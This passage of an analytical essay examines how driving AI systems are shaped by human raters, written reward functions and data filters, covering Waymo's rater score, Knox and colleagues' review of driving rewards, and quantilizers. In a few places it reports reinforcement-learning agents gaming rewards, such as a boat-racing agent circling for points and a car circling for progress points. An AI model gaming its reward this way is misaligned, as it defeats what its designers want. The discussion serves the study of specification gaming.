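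Tesla did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions, and Reuters did not see the videos. Seven of the former labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. This is weaker evidence about safety than it sounds, because annotators see only the clips managers assign them, many of which show failures. The former employees are better placed to report what managers told them to work on, but their accounts don't establish how much those instructions changed the cars' driving.

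According to Tesla's 2025 page for labelling jobs in Draper, applicants need no previous experience in AI or data labelling and will be trained on site. According to a Tesla advertisement for a supervisor, reposted on a jobs site, the supervisor will "own annotation policies", work with engineers and Tesla's AI leadership, and prioritise the queue of jobs as leadership directs. If the jobs match the advertisements, identifiable people write the policies, as premise (3) of the critics' argument requires.

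### Waymo's graded trajectories

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published much more about how its raters work. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 driving segments in which something rare happens, such as a scooter falling over or a flock of birds on the road. Waymo started with logs covering 6.4 million miles. Rules and a multimodal language model selected 0.1% of those miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that.

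For each segment, a rater watches the video and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame where the event is visible and the car has begun to respond. A machine-learning model proposes up to 64 trajectories from that moment. A program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three of these, at least one of which must be good driving, and scores each.

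Every trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A rater may deduct more when several faults occur together. The standard deductions for all five faults total 8 points, so any score below 2 depends on the rater's discretion. These deductions also set how much each fault counts relative to the others, so a near miss loses as many points as unnecessary braking and hesitation combined.

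The raters' tool shows camera images, a map, the other road users and the candidate trajectories. Raters can also move forward in time to see what the other road users did next, which a driver could not have known. They can therefore judge a trajectory partly by how it would have turned out. If a cyclist happened to ride straight, squeezing past might look safer in the tool than it would have seemed to a careful driver at the time. Filters that delete only the trips that end in a near miss have a more serious form of this problem.

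The three scored trajectories become references for the *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS), which grades a model's planned path. At 3 and at 5 seconds into the plan, a program measures how far the car is from each reference, along the road and sideways, and divides each distance by a tolerance. If $s_j$ is the score of reference $j$ and $d_j$ is the larger of the two ratios, the plan receives

$$\max_j \; s_j \times 0.1^{\max(d_j - 1,\; 0)}.$$

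The sideways tolerance is 1 metre at 3 seconds and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. The tolerance along the road is four times as large, and all the tolerances shrink by up to half at low speeds. A plan within the tolerances gets the reference's full score, and one at twice the tolerances gets a tenth of it. The program averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds and raises anything below 4 to 4.

These tolerances are large compared with the gap a driver leaves when passing a bicycle. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a pass that starts at 20 km/h and leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres. At that speed the sideways tolerance is 0.72 metres at 3 seconds and 1.29 metres at 5 seconds. A model that drives the same way but leaves 0.8 metres also earns 10. One that leaves half a metre earns 4 at 3 seconds and 10 at 5 seconds, for an average of 7. Because the formula takes the best match, adding a bad manoeuvre to the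 references can raise the score of a model that performs it. If the rater had included a half-metre pass and marked it down to 8 for safety, the model that leaves half a metre would earn 9 instead of 7.

The floor of 4 also means that a model that copies a trajectory raters scored 1 gets the same score as a model whose harmless plan resembles none of the references.

Xu and colleagues compared RFS with the usual measure, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. The recorded segments include both manual driving and driving by Waymo's software. Across 19 models submitted to a public leaderboard, the two measures had only a mild positive correlation. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances but a much lower RFS than most models. HMVLM had an RFS of 7.74, near the top, even though its average distance was larger than that of many models.

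Some of this gap must exist because distance is a crude measure. If the recorded driver waited behind the cyclist, a wide pass counts as an error, although raters may accept both. So we can't infer from the weak correlation how often raters disapproved of what the recorded driver did.

Researchers have also used RFS as a reward in reinforcement learning. Poutine, a model trained this way, reached an RFS of 7.99, while AutoVLA, trained with distance as the reward, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute most of Poutine's larger gain to its reward. But the two models also used different training data, and a model trained to raise a score can be expected to do well on it. An independent check, such as a comparison with crashes in simulation, would show whether the higher score also means better driving. Xu and colleagues report more modest checks, in which a baseline model's RFS rose from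 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on rare scenes, more cameras and repeated sampling, all of which they expected to help.

### Whose judgement a rating records

Raters may be applying their own values or somebody else's. One way to tell is to imagine different raters following the same guideline. If the grades would stay the same, whoever wrote the guideline specified the values by hand. Otherwise the grades record the raters' own views, and it matters who the raters are.

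Waymo's rubric mixes factual questions with matters of judgment. Two trained raters should usually agree on whether a trajectory runs a red light. Whether braking was "overly conservative" depends much more on the rater, and is the kind of preference that Elluswamy said no formula could capture. Waymo's engineers set the penalty for unnecessary braking at 1 point and left raters to decide when to apply it. Xu and colleagues don't report how many raters took part or how often they agreed, so outsiders can't tell how much judgments of braking varied.

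Sometimes a dataset of "human preferences" contains the preferences of one person. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories where the *NAVSIM* score seemed to misjudge human driving. The main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refining a guideline as he went and discarding pairs that were too ambiguous. He preferred the human's trajectory in 91.7% of the pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, and in 60.4% of those that differed only in progress. In the training set, the team marked the human's trajectory as better in all pairs of the first kind. GPT-5 labelled the 1,938 pairs of the second kind using instructions distilled from the guideline, which carried the author's preferences into the training data. On the test pairs, it matched his labels 82% of the time.

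Song and colleagues defend the arrangement as consistent. They chose comparisons because there is no widely accepted rubric for such trade-offs. They also criticised RFS for having no public rubric, which left the difference between a 7 and an 8 unclear. Xu and colleagues have since described a rubric for RFS, but it allows discretionary deductions, so the difference is still partly unexplained.

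Other projects have measured how much raters differ. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people compared trajectories in 92 scenarios. The median annotator agreed with the aggregate preference about 84% of the time. A single annotator with that rate of agreement would contradict the aggregate preference on about one label in six.

In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators each listed the acceptable actions for a scene, and their lists matched exactly for 78.5% of 1,768 samples. This measure is strict because one extra action counts as disagreement. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where annotators chose between staying in the lane cautiously, steering around and stopping. Tesla's puddle is a hazard of this kind, so annotators may disagree most in the situations where engineers especially rely on their judgment.

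*DriveJudge* (2026) removed pairs from *DriveCritic* that were still judged ambiguous after the first round of discarding, for instance a car that creeps forward against one that stays still. This is sound for testing a metric, because a forced choice between two good options adds noise. It is a drawback for training a car, because the car still has to creep or wait, and without a label the choice falls back on what the recorded drivers did.

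High agreement among annotators doesn't prove that the public shares a value, because a company can produce agreement by training raters to follow a rule. Disagreement at least suggests that people are using their own judgement, which can differ from the engineers'. In one Reasonable Crowd scenario, pedestrians moved too close to the car, and annotators mostly preferred that it keep its course instead of swerving, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. *ScenicRules* then ranked predictable driving above some safety rules for that scenario. An engineer writing rules from scratch might have given the pedestrians' fault no weight, and the pedestrians might have objected to counting it.

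Raters may also be answering a different question from the one engineers had in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a study of the human feedback used to train AI systems, showed people pairs of legal drives along the same route. In one pair, the car either stays behind a slow vehicle or overtakes it and gets further in the same time. A rater who chooses the overtake must trust the car to return to its lane without swerving. A rater who prefers to stay behind may value patience, or may doubt that the car can overtake safely. If engineers mistake that doubt for a preference for patience, they will train a cautious policy, and the label will be out of date once the car improves.

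Asking raters only for their personal judgement does not make them a sample of the public. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) encouraged 21 people to use their own judgement on pairs of simplified overhead videos, and states that the survey was not statistically representative. It used their answers to check whether a program's rankings looked reasonable. To claim that ratings express what road users want, a company would have to recruit people who drive, ride and walk near its cars, and let them decide the disputed questions. Neither Tesla's nor Waymo's arrangement is close to that, because Tesla advertises full-time labelling jobs under policies that supervisors are responsible for, and Waymo's raters work from a rubric.

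Waymo has at least published its point deductions, so anyone who thinks the deduction for a near miss should be more than 2 points can object. Tesla could publish its annotation policies too, and a single page might settle what its workers were supposed to do with "No Turn on Red" signs.

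## Written reward functions for driving and their known faults

Waymo's raters score three planned paths per recording, while a written reward function scores everything the car does, several times a second. Researchers have published such functions for driving for years. If curation is a reward function in another form, as its critics argue, it may have the same faults as the published ones.

### One reward, term by term

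In 2019 Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used reinforcement learning to train a simulated car to get through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, their program calculated the reward by adding up five terms.

| What the term scores | Points |
|---|---|
| Progress | The speed $v$ in m/s, or $10 - v$ if that is smaller |
| Smooth steering | −0.5 times the square of the steering angle in radians |
| Collision | −10 |
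| Lane position | −1 if the car is more than 2 metres from its route |
| Time | −0.1 |

The progress term peaks at 5 m/s (18 km/h), where it gives 5 points per step. Steering at 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, subtracts 0.02 points. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car gains in a fifth of a second of good driving. A collision also ends the trip, so the car loses whatever it would have gained later, but this deterrent weakens towards the end. On a 125-metre route, a faultless car scores 1,225 points in 25 seconds, and a car that crashes half a second before the finish scores only about 35 fewer.

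Only the items in the table affect the score, so the car gains no points for leaving a cyclist more room. A full stop at a stop sign lowers its score because the car earns no progress points while standing still.

### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reconstructed this reward in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which reviews 19 papers. They took every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study, wrote to the authors for missing details, and then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

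| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers clearly, 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | Does it prefer an obviously worse trip? | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does it accept before it favours staying parked? | All 9 accept more than a drunk teenager causes |
| Loopholes | Can the car collect points by driving badly? | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
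| Missing attributes | Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count one outcome twice? | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the car drove well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the training problem? | 9 of 10 papers |

Textbooks advise designers to reward what they want to achieve and leave the method to the learner, and the first check tests whether a reward function does this. The published reward functions gave cars credit for overtaking, steering straight or keeping to the middle of the lane. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The mild loophole came from a racing game, where the car missed the fastest line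 partly because it was rewarded for staying in the centre of the track.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Under the roundabout reward, the car that crashes scores 601.5, while the parked car loses 0.1 points per step until the time limit and scores −50. The collision penalty is 10 points and would have to exceed 661 to reverse this ranking. Only two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car higher, though one of the other seven was for the racing game, where a crash injures no one.

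Progress is hard to specify in a reward function, even when there are no crashes. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although most commuters would much prefer the second.

### How much risk a reward accepts

One of the two rewards that passed the second check came from Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections. It takes off 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and scored three outcomes:

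- The car crashes halfway: −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- The car waits until the 20-second time limit: −1.
- The car gets across: −0.2 + 1 = 0.8.

The *indifference point* is the success rate $p$ at which trying to cross is worth exactly as much as waiting:

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} = 0.835.$$

At that rate the car makes about 5.06 successful crossings for each crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. A crossing is about 20 metres, so the reward favours driving if the car covers more than 0.11 km between collisions.

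The strictest of the nine rewards allows a collision every 1.02 km, whereas Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 km. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points to require even those drivers' level of safety.

The indifference point also depends on settings that hardly look like values, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked, and this longer limit made the car more reckless. Waiting then loses the car 3 points instead of 1, and driving scores as well as waiting even with a crash every 47 metres.

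Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, since a car that has barely learned to drive crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty would teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start from a competent policy or raise the penalty gradually as the car improves. These were also research projects in simulators, and a company preparing a car for the road would presumably be more careful. Still, the penalties they used show how poorly people judge the trade-off between crashing and arriving by intuition. A penalty ten times the reward for arriving looks strict, but a car can crash often under it and still earn a positive total reward.

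Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers can add terms without inventing weights. Some prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life. Other terms have no obvious price, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes later than expected.

### The same checks on a data filter

Suppose a carmaker keeps only recordings from drivers who rarely brake hard. This rule fails the first check because it selects for a style of driving, when the outcome that matters is whether anyone gets hurt. Elluswamy gave a good counterexample in his 2025 talk, in which a car ahead spun towards a barrier and the Tesla braked hard, requesting about 4 m/s², before the other car bounced back into the Tesla's lane.

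The rule also fails the second check because, like a score based on jerk, it ranks a driver who brakes hard for a child below one who never reacts. The effect depends on how engineers apply the rule. Suppose that when a child runs into the road, 95% of drivers brake hard, 4% swerve and 1% do nothing. If the carmaker drops whole drivers, one hard brake only makes a driver somewhat less likely to pass the filter. If half of those who braked here pass, against 80% of the others, the clone brakes hard 92.2% of the time, swerves 6.2% and does nothing 1.6%. If the carmaker instead deletes every clip that contains a hard brake, the clone swerves 80% of the time and does nothing 20%. A written reward that penalised hard braking and left out collisions would also produce a car that never brakes hard.

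So the fault carries over, but a filter that spares most good responses does much less damage than the equivalent line in a reward. (How much less depends on the share of the data it removes.)

Omitting an attribute from a filter also does less harm than omitting it from a reward, for the same reason. A car trained on a reward is indifferent to anything the reward omits, while a car trained on filtered demonstrations still copies what the remaining drivers did. The braking rule has no term for cyclists, but the clone still gives them about as much room as those drivers did. This may be less room than the average driver gives, if people who rarely brake hard mostly live on fast rural roads, but the clone would still leave them room.

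Loopholes in a written reward also matter less when the reward is used to filter demonstrations. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, including manoeuvres that no driver would try. Knox and colleagues give the extreme example of a car that circles forever to collect progress points. A clone does not search, so it learns a loophole only if some drivers already use it. For example, the filter probably slightly favours running a yellow light, because doing so avoids a hard brake. Repeated rounds of filtering on the car's own driving would bring the search back.

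Nobody can run the third check on a filter, because weights on recordings assign no value to being in a situation and so cannot be used to judge whether a trip is worth its risk. The clone inherits roughly the caution of the drivers it copies, to the extent that it copies them well, instead of relying on a number that engineers set badly. This is a large practical advantage, because human drivers crash far less often than once every 110 metres. It also means that a carmaker can sell the car without stating how much risk is acceptable.

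Redundant terms compound in both reward functions and data curation. Two penalties for abrupt braking add up in a reward, while the effects of two filters multiply, so if each filter halves the weight on hard braking, a quarter of the weight remains.

The problem of trial-and-error tuning carries over completely from written reward functions to data curation. Musk says Tesla supplies more video when the car makes a bad decision, which is tuning by observed behaviour. Knox and colleagues worry that such tuning fits the situations designers happen to test and has unknown effects elsewhere. They accept it when the designer adjusts only an aid to learning and judges the result by a separate, fixed measure. By that standard, a carmaker could retune its data filters if it judged its cars by crashes per kilometre. But if it retunes until the driving looks right to its engineers, their impressions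 become the specification.

Incomplete description is probably a worse problem for data filters than for reward functions. Knox and colleagues could fill the gaps in the published rewards by writing to the authors, but carmakers treat their selection rules as confidential.

### Adding a short reward to imitation

Engineers can also combine the two methods, and let demonstrations supply what a short reward leaves out. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried this at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their policy maximises

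$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The second part is the cloning objective, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The reward has two terms:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{vehicle}} - 1,\; 0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0).$$

Here $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance past the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. A car that passes 60 centimetres from another loses 0.4 points per step. A car half a metre inside the road edge loses 0.5, and one a metre off the road loses the maximum of 2. The reward has no terms for comfort, progress or traffic lights, because Lu and colleagues expected the demonstrations to cover them.

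They compared this with cloning, with an imitation method that trains in simulation, and with training on the reward alone. They trained all four on the most difficult 10% of segments, as ranked by a network that predicts collisions and near misses. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
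| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, combining imitation with the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Over all segments, that imitation method did slightly better than the combination, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. Training on the reward alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, and in one case the car slowed in an intersection and was hit from behind by another car.

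When Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1% of the data, cloning got worse on hard segments, failing on 7.7% of them, because it needs many examples to pick up drivers' preferences. The combined method's failure rate rose only to 3.6%. A carmaker that trains only on dangerous scenes therefore risks more if it relies on imitation alone.

The combination still has a missing attribute, which is progress. The car covered only 88% of the distance human drivers covered, which suggests that the penalties for getting close to things made it too cautious. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car drove further with no major loss of safety, but a large one made it worse. They tuned the settings, including the 1-metre offsets and the balance between the two objectives, by trying many values, and they acknowledge that this balance remains a matter of judgement.

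Among 40 failures of each method, the combination clipped other objects 8 times, against 16 for imitation in simulation, and left the road twice instead of 8 times. But it had 7 collisions after encroaching on another lane, where imitation had none, and neither of the reward's two terms discouraged that. In another 15 cases a simulated vehicle ran into the car. The simulator replays the other vehicles from the recording, so they can't react when the car is somewhere the human driver was not. Some of those 15 collisions would probably not have happened on a real road.

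### Closed-loop training since 2025

In *closed-loop* training, the car's actions determine what it sees next. Simulators can now rebuild recorded streets well enough to train a camera-based policy this way. Several recent systems start with imitation and then train with a written reward in such a simulator. Lim and colleagues first train their network to copy recorded trajectories, then let it drive in NVIDIA's AlpaSim, where any collision, departure from the road or boundary crossing incurs a penalty and ends the episode. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios after a similar second stage.

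*PerlAD* (2026) tested the parts of its reward separately. Policies that controlled their speed by imitation alone often collided or never left the starting point. A reward for progress and distance helped, and the collision and lane-keeping terms each improved the results further.

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026), imitation and reinforcement learning run in parallel rather than in sequence. On a benchmark where human drivers score 94.8, the imitation policy scored 88.1, the same policy with a second model to re-rank its plans scored 90.2, and the parallel method scored 94.0. In one scene where the car in front braked heavily, the human driver and a policy trained by imitation first both braked, but the parallel policy changed lanes. The lane change may have been the better manoeuvre, or it may only have lost less progress.

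*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, using no human trajectories. In its simulator, copies of one policy drive every car, and a written reward adds up terms such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. The program draws new weights for each car in each episode and gives them to the network as input, so a single network learns to drive both cautiously and aggressively. A second network learns to imitate the first from simple rendered images, then adapts its vision to real images.

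On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, this policy scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same type of network trained on human trajectories. Nearly all of the gain came from scenes of medium difficulty, where it scored 38.8 against 8.0. On the most extreme scenes, the network trained on human trajectories was slightly ahead. With a stronger planner that scores many candidate paths, the overall gap shrank to 38.5 against 35.7. So a policy can drive competently without cloning human drivers, at least in simulation. But somebody still has to choose the weights the network uses on the road, and they face the same trade-offs as the designers in Knox and colleagues' review.

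*Improving While Deployed* (2026) also found results that favour human data. It trained on moments when a person took over from the car. In difficult simulated scenes, the original policy succeeded 70.87% of the time, direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and a method designed for imperfect takeovers reached 81.60%. Optimising predefined objectives worked slightly better when the car met oncoming traffic, which moves predictably, but helped little elsewhere. In one scene, the original car braked at 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the improved one braked earlier and at 3.8 m/s². A filter that favoured gentle braking would have pushed the car towards the worse response in that scene.

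*Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in reconstructed scenes. The final policy had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. A written pace rule in the program that taught the policy and a minimum speed imposed when the policy runs may be partly responsible. None of the experiments removed these two rules on their own, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

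All these gains come from simulators and are measured by scores with much the same terms as the rewards: collisions, staying on the road and progress. A policy trained on those terms should do well on them, as with Poutine and Waymo's rater score. The tests are much less informative about preferences that appear in neither the rewards nor the scores, such as when to go around a puddle.

### A score that beats human drivers

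The 94.8 above is a *PDM score*, the written score that the *NAVSIM* benchmark also uses to filter its scenes. It takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner. The policy sees the sensor data once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A program then drives a simulated car along that path while the other road users follow their recorded movements, and computes

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

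NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. TTC drops to 0 if, at any point, the car would hit something within a set time by keeping its current speed and heading. C depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within thresholds. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route divided by the distance the rule-based planner could safely cover.

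The human drivers score 100 on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 on comfort and 87.5 on progress. Their overall score is 94.8, and practically all of the missing 5.2 points are for progress. *DriveSuprim*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, took the paths that a trained model ranked highest and picked whichever one scored best in the simulation. The best of 4 candidates averaged 94.5, the best of 16 averaged 96.1 and the best of 256 averaged 98.7. The best of 256 also scored 100 on collisions and 97.1 on progress, so their whole advantage over the human drivers is the extra distance they cover in four seconds.

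This comparison is weak evidence of better driving for two reasons. First, the selection uses the recorded future, so it can pick a path through a gap that a driver could not yet know would stay open. *DriveSuprim* itself has to choose in advance and does less well, scoring 93.5. Its progress score (91.3) is higher than the humans', but its collision score (98.6) is lower. Second, the humans' perfect collision score is partly an artefact, because the filter removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80. Before the filtering, human drivers averaged 91.

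The progress term also treats the planner's distance as the correct distance to drive. *NAVSIM* states that imitation alone cannot solve this term, since its upper bound comes from a planner and not from people. A driver who hangs back from a hesitant pedestrian loses points. The original score ignores stop signs and traffic lights. Suppose the planner rolls through a stop sign and covers 12 metres, while a driver who stops completely covers 6. The driver's progress score is 0.5 and the total is 79, which is low enough for the benchmark's own filter to remove the driver's stop from the training data.

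The PDM score does help predict driving over longer stretches. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the PDM scores of eight methods with their results on Bench2Drive, a simulator test of 220 short routes where other cars react, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive results, and the collision term only 0.45. The older measure, average distance from the human path, had a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods, which was modest and not significant.

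These figures are rough because they come from only eight methods. The collision term varied little, with every method scoring between 97.8 and 99.5. Bench2Drive is also a written score, and it multiplies a car's result by 0.7 when the car drives too slowly. *SafeDrive* had the best collision score of the eight but came third on the PDM score and fifth on Bench2Drive, a drop that Wang and colleagues attribute to these penalties. Both formulas reward progress, so their agreement does not establish that passengers or cyclists would rank the methods the same way.

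The second version of the benchmark fixes some of the omissions. According to the formula in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), driving in the wrong direction or breaking a traffic-light rule now lowers the score through a multiplier, and the weighted average now includes lane keeping and a further comfort measure. The weight on progress in that average falls from 42% to 31%. The formula still has no term for stop signs.

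## How far selection can move a policy away from human driving

A car trained to maximise a score with no term for stop signs may run all of them if that covers more distance. Filtering recorded trips without checking for a harm has a milder effect, because the kept trips are still ones that people drove. If engineers keep a fraction $q$ of the recorded trips (the *keep fraction*), a harm can be at most $1/q$ times as common in the kept trips as in the full set.

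The proof takes two lines. Let $H$ be the trips that contain the harm and $K$ the trips that the filter keeps. Then

$$P(H \mid K) = \frac{P(H \cap K)}{P(K)}$$
$$\le \frac{P(H)}{q},$$

because the harmful trips that survive cannot outnumber all the harmful trips, and $P(K)$ is $q$.

Suppose a harm happens on 1 trip in 10,000 and engineers keep 1 trip in 200. Out of a million trips, 100 are harmful and engineers keep 5,000. Even if they keep all 100 harmful trips, the harm occurs on only 2% of the kept trips. The rate can come near 2% only if the filter favours something the harmful trips have in common. If the harm is unrelated to the filter's criterion, its rate stays at about 1 in 10,000.

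The same argument applies to severity, since selection can raise the average of any non-negative cost by a factor of at most $1/q$. It gives no useful limit on common behaviour. If 10% of drivers squeeze past cyclists and the keep fraction is 3%, the kept data could consist entirely of drivers who do this.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an AI design on this limit in a 2016 paper. She was worried about programs with incomplete goals, such as one that trades stocks for profit even if that crashes the market. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) says that a quantilizer picking from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of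 the original distribution, and one picking from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Under that guarantee, each action can have at most $1/q$ times its original probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions the most probability allowed until the total reaches 1.

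*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a version of quantilization that ranks human demonstrations by a written reward and clones the top fraction. A carmaker that ranks trips by smoothness and clones the smoothest 10% would be using this kind of quantilizer. The limit on how far selection can move the policy also applies to filters with no ranking, because the proof depends only on the fraction of demonstrations kept.

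An agent trained to maximise a written reward has no such limit. In Carey's first example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its highest score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. If people had played that way in one game in a million, a clone of the top 1% of games would circle in at most 1 game in 10,000.

The limit applies to harms, but not to the overall value of the driving. Suppose that 99 trips in 100 include a small courtesy worth 1 point, and the other trip includes a harm worth −99. The filter's criterion includes neither, and the average per trip is zero. If the filter keeps 3% of the trips, including all the harmful ones, a third of the kept trips are harmful and the average falls to about −32. The harm becomes about 33 times as common, which is within the limit, but nobody could have predicted the size of the loss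 from knowing that human driving was fine on average.

Carey writes this as a formula. If the unscored part of performance averages at least $-k$ among the demonstrators and never exceeds $c$, its average after filtering is at least

$$-\frac{k + (1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

When the unscored part can only be harmful, $c$ is 0 and the loss is at most $k/q$. When its possible benefit has no limit, the formula gives no bound, and only a clone of all the demonstrations keeps its guarantee. I think this matters less for driving than for a general-purpose AI system, because the main benefit of a trip is that people reach their destination, and a sensible filter keeps the trips that get them there.

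### What carmakers keep

The Chinese company Li Auto is one of the few carmakers to have published a keep fraction. Its head of smart-driving development, Lang Xianpeng, said in KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla* that only 3% of the company's 800,000 owners, or 24,000 people, qualify as high-quality drivers. Li Auto's teams set the standard through their own subjective evaluations. The standard excludes even very skilled drivers if they often speed up or slow down sharply, steer suddenly or trigger the automatic emergency brake. Lang gave the same figure to a Wallstreetcn reporter and called these owners "experienced drivers" (Chai, 2024, *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla*).

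The table applies the limit to Li Auto's figure and to several other selections.

| Selection | Keep fraction | Limit ($1/q$) | Highest rate for a harm seen on 1 trip in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the worst 5% of drivers (invented) | 95% | 1.05 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Li Auto's high-quality drivers | 3% | 33 | 1 in 300 |
| One trip in 200 (invented) | 0.5% | 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Waymo's dataset of rare events | 0.03% | 3,333 | 1 in 3 |

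A filter that removes only reckless drivers can do almost no harm by accident. The selection in the Waymo row is less alarming than it looks, because it mostly concerned what happened around the car, and choosing situations doesn't by itself favour one response over another.

If ordinary Li Auto owners crash once every 800,000 km, the selected owners crash once every 24,000 km in the worst case. That would be a terrible record, but a crash every 1.02 km is acceptable under the strictest of the nine published rewards that Knox and colleagues examined.

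Li Auto's 3% is a share of owners, but the limit depends on the share of driving. If the selected owners drive half as much as the average owner, they account for 1.5% of the driving and the limit is 67. If they drive twice as much, it is 17. Li Auto also trains on only part of what these owners record. Lang spoke of millions of clips, each several seconds long, and three million ten-second clips would be about 21 minutes for each selected owner. If Li Auto picked those minutes at random, the limit would not change, because a random sample keeps every rate about the same. If it picked them by how the owner drove, the effective keep fraction would be far below 3%, and the limit might be too high to be useful.

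### How the car can exceed the limit

The proof applies to the recordings, but passengers care about how the car trained on them drives. Its driving can differ from the recordings because a filter on whole trips selects partly for luck, which a car cannot copy.

In the earlier example of the child who runs into the road, 95% of drivers brake hard and 1% do nothing, but a clone that never saw a hard brake does nothing 20% of the time. Suppose a child runs out on 1 trip in 100,000, so that drivers fail to react on 1 trip in 10 million. If engineers delete every trip with a hard brake, and this removes 10% of all trips, the limit is 1.11. The kept trips stay within it, but mainly because hardly any of them contain a child. The clone will meet children as often as drivers do, so it fails to react on 1 trip in 500,000, or 20 times the drivers' rate.

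The limit for the clone depends on the fraction of recordings the filter keeps in each situation. When a child ran out, the filter kept only 5% of the recordings, which gives a limit of 1/0.05 = 20, and the clone reached it. A filter can therefore keep a large share of the whole dataset but very little of it in the situations that matter. Li Auto's rule would do less damage here, because it drops whole drivers, and only for frequent sharp braking.

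Filtering by outcome can also make the data look safer than the car trained on it will be. Suppose that 1% of drivers overtake on a blind bend and that 1 in 50 of them crashes. A filter for fast, crash-free trips might keep only the blind overtakers who did not crash. The kept data contains no crashes, but a policy cloned from it overtakes on every trip and crashes on 2% of them, compared with 0.02% for the original drivers.

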